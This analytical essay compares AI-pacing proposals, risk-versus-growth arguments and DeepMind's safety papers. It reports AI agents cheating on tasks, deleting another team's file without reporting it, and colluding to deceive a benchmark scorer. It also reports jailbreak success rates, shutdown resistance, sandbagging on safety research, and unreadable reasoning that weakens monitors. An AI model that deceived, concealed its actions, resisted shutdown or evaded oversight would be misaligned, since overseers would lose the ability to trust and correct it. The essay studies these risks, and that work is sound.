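Amodei made more specific proposals on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future AI more capable.

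The effect of the two-week wait depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a lab finishes one every 90 days, the wait takes up about 16% of the time between models. If the interval fell to 28 days, it would take up half. A self-improvement loop could complete at most 26 rounds a year. The rule would therefore have little effect at present but could slow a very fast takeoff.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's new proposal hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe choice was to stop. He now writes that he should have said slowing to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the process would take six more generations of Anthropic's models once it took off, so the six waits would total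 84 days.

Even those 84 days overstate the delay, because during the two weeks Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, run more copies of it, or start a larger training run. The rule removes only the newest model's advantage over the previous one, and it applies only to Anthropic. Amodei calls it a "first small step".

### How long a slowdown could last

A slowdown among American companies can last only as long as their lead over whoever refuses to join, unless they are willing to fall behind. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for about that long, study alignment with AI systems that were almost superintelligent, and then, just before their rivals could overtake them, release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. He calls this plan dangerous and would prefer a global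 pause, but he objects to telling individual companies that they must stop regardless of what others do. He thinks that would give up the backup plan while hardly improving the chances of a global pause.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the American lead over China is far too short for the many years of slowdown needed to make the risk very small, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants American developers to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to convince the Chinese government that they are serious, with negotiations to follow. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian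 states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn how to align a superintelligence. American companies might manage it within their lead if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten, however well they cooperate.

Any agreement with China would also need a way to check that both sides comply. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND, which recommends that the United States keep its options open because nobody yet knows which policy is best. Its recommended steps include developing technology to verify possible agreements and finding out how much computing power AI developers have at home and abroad. Computing power is a promising target for verification because large data centers are hard to hide, whereas an inspector could easily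 miss a few researchers with a better algorithm. A limit on computing power would also slow all four pathways at once.

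## How the essay weighs risk against economic scale

A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know roughly what it would give up and what harm it would avoid. The essay's growth forecasts, such as the billion-fold rise in the number of agents, indicate how much machine thinking there may be but don't directly measure how much good or harm it will do.

### Which claims carry numbers

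Sources name several benefits, but these are hard to measure. Koumpouras (2026), in *Google Deepmind*, an article for the Greek technology site Techmaniacs, lists faster discoveries in medicine and clean energy, and Gigazine adds discoveries in materials. In the June report, Genewein and colleagues write that nobody can say today whether an ASI could cure all kinds of diseases or make fusion power work.

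Genewein and colleagues come close to putting a figure on the gains in one passage of the June report, where they suggest that automation might fit a century of ordinary economic growth into ten years. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century. Matching that in a decade would require growth of about 22% a year. They offer this comparison as a way to define progress, not as a forecast.

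They say even less about the size of the harms. Where they discuss accidents, public backlash and the goals an ASI might pursue, they don't rank the harms or estimate how likely each one is or how many people it would affect. Press coverage of the essay gives no sign that Genewein goes further.

Economic scale is also more prominent because, unlike the risks, it has its own section. Koumpouras's opening three-point summary mentions cheaper AI, faster science and the need to prepare, but no specific harm. This is one journalist's selection, though other readers may well remember the same things.

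The June report describes how the backlash to a serious accident could make risk outweigh gain in practice. Genewein and colleagues also note that some companies' safety policies treat pauses and limits on capability as legitimate when there isn't enough evidence of safety. An accident can only stop development if people are still able to react afterward. A rule requiring evidence of safety could work before an accident, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Genewein and colleagues don't propose a standard.

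### "Opportunity" and "pressure for change"

According to Gigazine, Genewein concludes that people should anticipate both broad opportunity and pressure for change. Gigazine was paraphrasing in Japanese, so the exact wording is weak evidence of what he meant. The conclusion implies that he expects large effects of both kinds, and probably that he would advise institutions to prepare early, but not that he expects the gains to exceed the harms. People who want to pause AI research and people who want to speed it up could both accept it.

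"Pressure for change" also suggests something people can respond to, as when a school revises its courses or a legislature rewrites its tax laws. The phrase fits unemployment fairly well, but not a disaster that leaves nobody to adapt.

The June report also allows for a much milder future, in which AGI is a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. The economic scale and the risk would then both be smaller, since scale can increase AI's harms as well as its benefits.

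### How scale creates risk

Cheap AI lets a small laboratory try thousands of ideas for drugs, or a criminal make thousands of attempts at something harmful. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives some idea of what repeated attempts could achieve. The company's testers tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop AI models from helping with biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

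If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of getting past the safeguards after 11 attempts on Neon or 24 on Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because a safeguard that blocks an attack once may block it every time, and companies can ban users who keep trying. An attacker who got past a safeguard would also still have much to do to build a weapon. But an attacker could use cheap AI to generate many different attempts.

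Genewein and colleagues also point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which gives developers an economic reason to let agents work with less of it. Agents then rely more on their own internal objectives, which makes them more likely to pursue goals such as acquiring resources in ways nobody intended.

Falling prices would strengthen this incentive. If an agent's run costs $100 and a person charges $10 to review it, the review is about 9% of the total cost. If runs become four times cheaper each year and the price of a review stays the same, the review will be 86% of the total after three years and more than 99% after six. A company could then save almost all of that total by dropping the review. The starting prices are invented, but under the June report's forecast the review's share would rise unless reviews became cheaper too.

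### A worked example: failures under tenfold growth

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Genewein or Gray Swan. The number of failures in a year equals the number of agent runs times the failure rate. If the number of runs grows tenfold each year, the failure rate must fall by 90% each year to keep the number of failures constant.

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

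Suppose operators run agents a million times in the first year, using a model that cheats as often as Neon. In the second year they all switch to a model that cheats as rarely as Astra, and after that the cheating rate stops falling.

| Year | Agent runs | Failures at 8.0% throughout | Failures with the switch to 0.8% | Rate that would keep failures at 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 80,000 | 80,000 | 8.0% |
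| 2 | 10 million | 800,000 | 80,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 100 million | 8 million | 800,000 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 1 billion | 80 million | 8 million | 0.008% |

Reducing the failure rate from 8.0% to 0.8% offsets one year of growth. To keep offsetting growth, the rate would have to fall to one failure in 12,500 runs by the fourth year.

Developers might keep up with this growth for a while. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5 cheated 14.1% of the time and its successor, Opus 5.5, 4.1%. This 3.4-fold improvement would offset a little over six months of growth at a rate of tenfold a year. Two such improvements a year would keep the number of failures from rising, but Anthropic would have to repeat them every year, and the easiest fixes probably come first.

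Confirming such a low failure rate would also be hard. To be 95% confident that a model cheats in fewer than one run in 12,500, a tester would need to see about 37,500 runs without any cheating. The computing for those runs would become cheaper along with everything else, but deciding whether the model cheated in each one is harder, and is the evaluation problem again.

### What the example assumes

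The example treats a rate from test scenarios as if it were the rate in ordinary use. The actual rate may be lower, because many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut, or higher, if agents behave better when they suspect a test. The measurements are also imprecise. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover only 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

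The gap between Neon and Astra shows that a much lower rate of cheating than Neon's is already possible. It doesn't show how fast models improve, because the two are rival models that came out at about the same time. Cheating is also only one kind of failure. Google's newest models were among the strongest in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

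The number of runs may not grow as fast as effective compute either, because tasks may get longer. A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to cheat.

Agents' failures can also be connected. Faisal reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. Someone counting failures could record this as one or as 1,200, and neither count would be a good measure of the damage.

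The example also counts every failure equally, which is probably its biggest weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. It uses a language model to sort the reports into categories, and rates the harm in each case. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, 38% caused losses that people could recover from, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, so severe cases probably make up a smaller share of all failures.

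Minor cheating may still be a warning of worse behavior. Faisal cites Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

Whether the growing total of failures matters depends on the kind of harm. If runs and failures both grow tenfold, users get ten times as much work done, and each run is as likely to fail as before. People may accept this when the typical failure wastes an hour. But if a single failure could do irreversible harm to everyone, the total matters. If one run in a billion caused such a disaster, a million runs a year would carry a 0.1% chance of at least one. If the number of runs grew tenfold each year, that chance would rise to 63% a year after three years. It would be lower if the same rare flaw caused most of the disasters, because they would then come in clusters.

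### People who put extinction first

Some researchers consider a disaster of this kind the main issue. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They agree with Genewein that progress is unlikely to stop at the human level, but argue that an ASI would very likely pursue goals and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build ASI with anything like current methods. Nobody would then be alive to benefit from new medicines.

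The June report covers some of the same issues in a calmer tone. Genewein and colleagues explain that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources, save time and resist shutdown, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. They call resistance to shutdown a technical problem with known theoretical solutions, such as designing agents to be indifferent to interruption. But they concede that turning this theory into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems is still an open challenge.

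Genewein and colleagues also consider safer kinds of ASI. An agent whose goal was to gain knowledge would tend to avoid irreversible changes. It would also have a reason to cooperate, since sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. An "oracle" would only answer questions. If its goal was to predict accurately, it could still be dangerous, because it would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking questions with predictable answers. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to favor autonomous agents anyway.

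The disagreement with MIRI is therefore more about how likely the dangers are than about which ones are possible. A design that is safe in theory helps only if developers can give a real system the goal they intended. Bensinger and colleagues think this is very unlikely with today's methods, while Genewein and his co-authors leave the question open.

Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, as saying he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was over 50%. Neither figure comes from a model that others can check.

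Even a rough probability of extinction makes it possible to compare risk with gain. If a one-year delay means losing a year of AI's benefits but lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, it is worthwhile as long as extinction would destroy more than 100 times the value of those benefits. If the delay lowers the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, extinction would have to destroy more than 10,000 times their value. The decision depends heavily on how much safer a delay would make us, which we can't learn from a forecast of computing power.

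Others have forecast rapid growth and still given the dangers a central place. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which the June report cites on growth rates, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a century of progress in a decade. The first of their "grand challenges" is an AI takeover, and others include highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power and the lock-in of values. They then ask which challenges arise early and which could be left until an aligned superintelligence can help. People can set priorities this way without agreeing on the probabilities.

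### The best reply, and a critic from the other side

The best defense of Genewein is that he is describing technical routes to superintelligence, not judging whether anyone should pursue them. He and his colleagues deliberately left human flourishing out of the June report, though they call for much more research on the social effects. Utopian and dystopian forecasts both depend, they point out, on how capable machines will be and when, so people who fear extinction need to know this as much as investors do.

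Other essays from the DeepMind Institute cover some topics that Genewein's essay leaves out, including safety and economic policy. In *Principles for a new utopianism*, Stephen Cave argues that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI.

This defense works well for the June report, which clearly states its limits, but less well for the essay, because the Institute promises a discussion of risks in its description. The defense also doesn't justify leaving failure rates out of a technical forecast, since they are as technical as the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues want forecasters to track quantities like the cost of a calculation and AI's productivity in particular industries. They could easily add how often AI agents fail and how much damage those failures do.

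*A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, criticizes the June report for being too modest about what ASI could do. It quotes the report's warning that ASI would not be certain to cure aging, build nanobots or upload human brains. The writer suspects that the researchers actually think ASI may well be capable of such things, and notes that Hassabis expects advanced AI to achieve technological marvels. The suspicion is reasonable, since the passage says only that these achievements are not certain. But a system with such abilities would also be far more dangerous if it had the wrong goals or the wrong owner.

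## Comparison with DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety

Google DeepMind published a much fuller account of AI's dangers 19 months before Genewein's essay. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains in more than 100 pages how a developer could keep AGI from doing severe harm. Rohin Shah leads the lab's work on AGI alignment and safety. Genewein is not among the paper's 30 authors. Three of them, Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe and Samuel Albanie, also co-wrote the June report.

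### Severe harm, and how capable the AI is

Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean an incident serious enough to significantly harm humanity. A disaster that permanently destroyed humanity would clearly count, but a fatal self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. Shah and colleagues do not set a threshold between these extremes, and say that society should set it, not Google DeepMind.

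For ordinary risks, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" favors "observe and mitigate", in which a developer releases a technology in stages, watches for problems and fixes them. Acting too early can backfire, and the paper notes that deregulating airlines brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But developers can't wait for the first accident if it might be a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation.

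Precaution means choosing safeguards before there is much evidence about the danger, so some will turn out to be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues deal with this by working now on risks they can foresee from current trends and deferring more speculative ones until there is better evidence. They defer the new risks that superintelligence would bring, including much of what Genewein covers.

Shah and colleagues plan for an "Exceptional AGI", which does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They adapted the term from "Levels of AGI", a scheme published by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in November 2023 that tied risks to an AI's capability and autonomy. According to Shah and colleagues, Morris's group expected many of the most severe concerns to emerge at about this level.

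The June report places AGI at the median on the same scheme, well below the system in the 2025 paper, and its ASI is far above that system. Levels of capability and autonomy also don't reflect how many AIs are running at once, which matters a great deal in Genewein's forecasts.

### The four risk areas

Shah and colleagues group risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because that determines which remedies might work.

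- Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI, against the developer's wishes. For example, a hacker might use an AI to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment is harm that an AI knowingly causes against the developer's intent. An AI might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that people can't fault.
- Mistakes are harms that an AI causes without realizing it. An AI that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
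- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems. Changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

The areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues don't claim to cover every risk. They also split some familiar fears, such as losing control of AI, between areas. Loss of control is misuse if a person deliberately lets it happen, misalignment if an AI takes control against its developer's wishes, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over decisions until they are no longer in charge.

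The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which take up about 50 of its pages. It sets mistakes aside on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and will probably work about as well for AI.

DeepMind's 2025 paper leaves out structural risks for a different reason. Each one tends to need its own response, often a new norm or institution that a single AI developer can't create. Leaving them out for this reason doesn't imply that the risks are small.

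One structural risk mentioned in DeepMind's 2025 paper, the gradual loss of human influence, could be as bad as any other in the paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. That need disappears if machines become the better choice for most jobs and decisions. Companies under pressure to replace people would also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making the trend harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent without any AI seizing power.

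Their argument also applies to the negative income tax that DeepMind's researchers recommend, because a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, even while it pays them an income.

Even the two areas that the paper does cover, misuse and misalignment, can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They show that, in principle, alignment doesn't have to increase misuse, and an AI that followed its developer's intent could refuse to help the terrorist. But they think good governance and controls on what an AI can do are still essential.

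### Amplified oversight

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would test whether a model has dangerous abilities, restrict access to them if it does, and have a team of testers try to defeat the restrictions. Misalignment is harder to prevent, because the developer has to judge the AI's work to train it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person judging whether a move by AlphaGo is good. A trainer who can't tell may reward answers that only look right.

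Amplified oversight uses AI to help people judge AI. The goal is a verdict as good as one from a person who understood all of the AI's reasons for its answer and had unlimited time to reflect. In one version, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other gains by exposing it, and the judge only has to decide whether the objection is sound.

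This can reduce a question that is too hard for the judge to a manageable one. Suppose an AI writes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. As with iterated amplification, this works only if the error is visible in a particular step.

People may also misjudge even simple questions. Shah and colleagues suggest modeling such biases and correcting for them. Two copies of a model may share a blind spot, and then neither will raise the objection. If there are too many debates for people to judge, another AI will have to judge them, and the developer will need a reason to trust it.

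Amplified oversight is the paper's main answer to the evaluation problem that Genewein raises. According to the paper, the method should work for an AI moderately more capable than its overseer, even if it would fail for a superintelligence. It would therefore stop working somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, the two endpoints of Genewein's essay.

Good judgments are only useful if the developer collects them on the right tasks. An AI can behave well in training and badly in unfamiliar situations, so developers would search for cases where it fails and train on those. As a backup, they would treat the AI like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can access, keeping records, and having cheaper systems pass suspicious behavior to more capable ones for review.

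The backup can contain a misaligned AI but can't make it helpful. This matters because Shah and colleagues expect that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, AI would do most safety research, with each aligned system helping to align the next. Unlike an aligned system, a misaligned one under guard might do poor work on purpose, and people would struggle to notice because new research is hard to check.

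### The five assumptions

#### The current paradigm continues

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep building the most advanced AI in broadly the way they do now. They define this approach loosely, as large amounts of computing and data, learning and search, and better algorithms. Their examples of real alternatives are systems that barely learn and emulations of human brains. They argue that today's methods have a long lead in money and trained staff, that investors have little reason to switch while progress continues, and that no rival looks nearly as promising.

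Genewein treats a paradigm shift as one of four routes to ASI. He would count any substantial departure from today's basic method as a paradigm shift, but some of those changes would still fit the 2025 paper's definition of the current paradigm, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Shah and colleagues also make their case mainly for the years to 2030, while Genewein sets no such limit.

Today's methods might instead stop making AI much more capable. Shah and colleagues think this would make much of their research less relevant but would also make severe harm less likely. That is less reassuring if Genewein is right that companies would move their effort to other pathways, because this could bring about the paradigm shift that Shah and colleagues' plan is least prepared for.

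#### Human ability is no ceiling

Both works assume that AI can surpass the most capable people. Shah and colleagues note that the best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest any person has reached is 2882. By the standard formula, the program would score about 98.8% of the points in a match against that person. Such successes have spread to harder problems, and individual AI systems have become more general.

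In the 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and found none. Fourteen months later, the June report included a candidate, the "abstraction barrier", which might keep AI from forming concepts that people don't already have. Genewein and colleagues treat it as a possible obstacle rather than a proven limit, so the two positions are compatible. If the barrier were real, an AI could still be faster and more knowledgeable than any expert, and overseeing it would still be difficult.

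#### Timelines are uncertain

The 2025 paper calls it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but notes that forecasts vary widely and have a poor record. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, and a 13-year shift in one year is a good reason not to rely on either date.

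Because AGI could come soon, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers can quickly add to the way they already build AI. The June report doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, since it describes what may follow. A drawback of Shah and colleagues' approach is that safeguards fitted closely to today's models are the most likely to fail if the models change. They acknowledge that slower, more fundamental research is also worth funding.

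#### Progress may accelerate

Both works treat it as a serious possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Shah and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to software research, which must exceed 1 for growth to become hyperbolic when hardware is fixed. The estimate for computer chess was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true figure could easily be on either side of 1. In four other areas the median was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. These estimates are a reason to plan for explosive growth, but they don't show that it is likely.

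METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes the assumption look better founded than it did in April 2025. The finding also adds urgency to the proposed remedy of using AI to speed up safety research too. Suppose a safeguard needs two years of work at today's pace, and the danger it addresses is three years away. If AI makes all research four times as fast, the safeguard will be ready in six months and the danger will arrive in nine. If safety research only doubles in speed, the safeguard will take twelve months and come too late.

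Shah and colleagues expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally at first, since both involve tasks like writing code and preparing data. They say it is hard to predict whether this will last. The difficulty of checking results may hurt safety research more, because a more capable model is often easier to recognize than a more honest one.

#### Change is roughly continuous

In the 2025 paper, continuity means that AI's general ability should not jump if computing power, data and research effort rise gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because those inputs might themselves grow very quickly. Some surprises are consistent with continuity, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

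DeepMind's 2025 paper found only a few tasks in the literature on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. One was a set of mathematical word problems, where that step involved more than ten times as much training compute. Scores averaged over many tasks tended to rise smoothly.

Genewein and colleagues also expect a series of changes rather than a single leap, though they are mostly describing effects on society. Their agent coordination pathway fits the assumption of smooth progress less well. The most convincing objections that Shah and colleagues found involve thresholds beyond which several abilities appear together. The coordination thresholds that Imas, Koh and Legg describe may be examples, and without scaling laws for groups of agents, nobody can say how smooth the change would be.

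The plan depends on continuity, because putting off work on superintelligence is reasonable only if the dangerous abilities become apparent early enough for researchers to respond.

### What a paradigm shift would do to safety methods

Shah and colleagues say that after a paradigm shift, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They don't assess each method separately, but some would probably be less affected than others.

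Training an AI to behave well works only if the AI learns from feedback. Amplified oversight could work on a new kind of system if that system, or another AI, could explain its answers in terms people understand. Tools for reading a model's internal workings would work less well, because researchers design them for particular kinds of network.

Access limits, secure computers and isolation depend least on how an AI works, so they would probably be the least affected if that changed. These measures are meant to contain a bad AI, and developers might have to rely on them at the point when they understood their systems least. But containment can't produce a good AI that helps to align its successors.

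A much smaller change could also undo a safety method such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this method promising but imperfect and say it may not last. They ask developers to consider how design decisions will affect it. Their co-authors include Legg, Dafoe and Anca Dragan from Google DeepMind, and Mark Chen from OpenAI.

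In September 2026, news came out that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, the technique lets the model work outside the step-by-step thinking typical of reasoning models. Recurrent depth generally means passing information through the same layers of a network several times before the network writes anything, which allows more of the reasoning to happen where nobody can read it. Astra still learns by using large amounts of data and computing power, so it belongs to the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it.

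Recurrent depth may also weaken one of the 2025 paper's reasons for deferring a risk. The risk is that an AI able to reason powerfully enough while in use might form new concepts, and that its goals might drift as a result. The paper defers this risk partly because current designs give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning to train faster, so the necessary reasoning might not arise "without significant architectural innovation". Recurrent depth is roughly that kind of innovation, though there is no public evidence that it makes a model's goals drift.

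Shah and Dragan, who are first and last author on the 2025 paper, also wrote "The case for reasoning transparency", which argues for keeping AI's reasoning readable. The DeepMind Institute published it in September, so Genewein's essay is not the Institute's only recent statement on safety.

Companies may not voluntarily keep their models' reasoning readable as a safeguard if unreadable reasoning works better. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026), published the day before Genewein's essay, argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. A lab that kept its models readable might fall behind competitors that didn't, so a technical choice about readability becomes a structural risk.

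### Where the essay's risks fall

The table sorts the essay's main risks using the definitions in the 2025 paper. The sorting is an interpretation, and Genewein doesn't organize his sections by these categories.

| Risk in the essay | Closest area | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid disruption of jobs, education and politics | Structural | Many employers each make a reasonable choice |
| Progress too fast for institutions | Structural | One lab that slowed down would change little |
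| Competition that defeats a slowdown | Structural | No single company or state is at fault |
| False information in a group of agents | Misuse, mistakes or structural | Depends on whether someone planted it and how it spread |
| Manipulation and collusion among agents | Misalignment or structural | Depends on whether one developer could have prevented it |
| AI output that people can't check | Misalignment or mistakes | Depends on whether the AI knows about the errors |
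| Use by rogue actors, and accidents | Misuse and mistakes | A person intends the harm, or nobody does |

Structural risks are the largest group, but only three of the seven rows are clearly structural. They are a majority only if risks among groups of agents also count as structural, and those risks are harder to classify than they look.

In the simulated mathematics conference, 14 of 100 agents cheated. Under the 2025 definition, this was mainly misalignment, although Paglieri and colleagues blamed the design of the institution, which sounds structural. All 100 agents ran on one model and relied on one checker, so a better-aligned model or a sound checker would have prevented the cheating. The same behavior would have been a structural risk if the agents had come from 50 companies and traded in an open market, because no one company could have fixed the problem by improving its own model.

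A developer that centrally runs a large collective of agents is responsible for all of it and can apply the methods in the 2025 paper, but a market of agents with many owners needs shared rules.

Shah and colleagues partly foresaw this difficulty. In their approach to misuse, they assume that dangerous abilities will appear in advanced models from a few large developers, which can then restrict access. They warn that such abilities might instead come from combining components that are each easy to reproduce. A bad actor could then rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards. Genewein's agent coordination pathway could produce this kind of system.

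The essay's table includes misuse and misalignment, but Genewein treats them partly as things that could slow progress toward ASI, while Shah and colleagues treat both as harms to prevent. The June report is closer to their view in places, such as its discussion of agents that resist shutdown.

The essay's list of harms also includes military and political abuse, but the 2025 paper's definition of misuse excludes some of these cases because it requires the use to go against the developer's intent. If a government used an AI to suppress its opponents and the developer approved, the harm would not count as misuse. It would not count as misalignment either, because the AI would be doing what its developer wanted. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are not exhaustive, but this gap matters more as AI gives more power to whoever controls it.

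A second reason job losses are outside the paper's scope is that it deals with severe incidents, and unemployment that builds up over ten years is not an incident. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this distinction could be dangerous because a slow decline in people's influence might be just as hard to reverse as a sudden disaster.

Other researchers at the lab have worked on structural risks. *Virtual Agent Economies*, which proposes ways to steer markets of agents, came out five months after the safety paper. Three of its seven authors, Matija Franklin, Joel Leibo and Iason Gabriel, later co-wrote the June report, the same number as from the safety paper. This research probably had a large influence on the essay's discussion of groups and markets. The lab may have divided the subject between teams, which is sensible as long as someone also looks at risks that span both areas, such as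 misaligned agents in a badly designed market.

### Criticism and the authors' position

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2025) that the 2025 paper was an "admirable effort" but that much more was needed. Fortune also described the paper as taking subtle jabs at Anthropic and OpenAI, though the paper's own wording is milder. The paper describes its approach as putting more emphasis than Anthropic's on robust training, monitoring and security. It treats automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, whereas OpenAI had presented it as the main aim.

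*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts part of the criticism in advance. It describes itself as a research agenda with many open problems, and says that governance is at least as important as the technical work. If one developer adds safeguards and another doesn't, a criminal can use the less secure system. A race between developers could also undo any one developer's restraint.

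"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" argues that nobody can design good safeguards for superintelligent abilities that nobody can yet describe. Rohin Shah, one of its authors, made a similar point about his team's planning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and stressed that his opinions were his own. He said the team usually looks three months to five years ahead and doesn't aim to know how to align superintelligence before doing anything else.

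This is a reasonable way to run a research team, but it is weaker as a plan for the whole transition. If AI research accelerated sharply, five years of expected progress might happen in one, and the team would face the deferred problems while still working on the earlier ones. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" answers that AI would speed up safety work as well, but this leaves open whether safety research can keep pace.

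*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more explicit than Genewein's essay about whether AGI is worth the danger. It takes the position that the benefits outweigh the risks if developers take appropriate precautions. To illustrate the benefits, it cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that raising living standards worldwide to a level considered respectable in a rich country would be worth about $13,500 trillion, over 100 times what the world economy produces in a year. It gives no comparable figure for the risks, so its conclusion is a judgment rather than a calculation. That judgment also depends on precautions that the paper describes as unfinished.

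Events in 2026 have tested those precautions. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. Developers can therefore now partly observe misalignment, though they still have to anticipate it.

The evidence that AI systems are safe is still poor. Shah and colleagues want developers to make "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. The simplest argues that an AI could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but they warned that this argument might soon stop working. The alternatives are to show that people would catch harmful behavior in time, that training gave the AI the right goals, or that researchers understand the model well enough to certify it. Cotra writes that companies still don't make standardized claims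 about risk that others can check. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to pass the test.

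## Comparison with DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is Google's current policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. It names abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack or speeding up AI research. The company tests its models for these abilities and sets out what it will do if it finds them. Google wrote this policy and can revise it, but the policy has more practical force than Genewein's essay because staff have to apply it before they release a new frontier model.

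### Origins and versions

The approach goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several organizations published in May 2023. They argued that developers should test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or building new AI systems, and separately whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. They also warned that such tests would miss risks that depend heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model, as many of the risks in Genewein's essay do.

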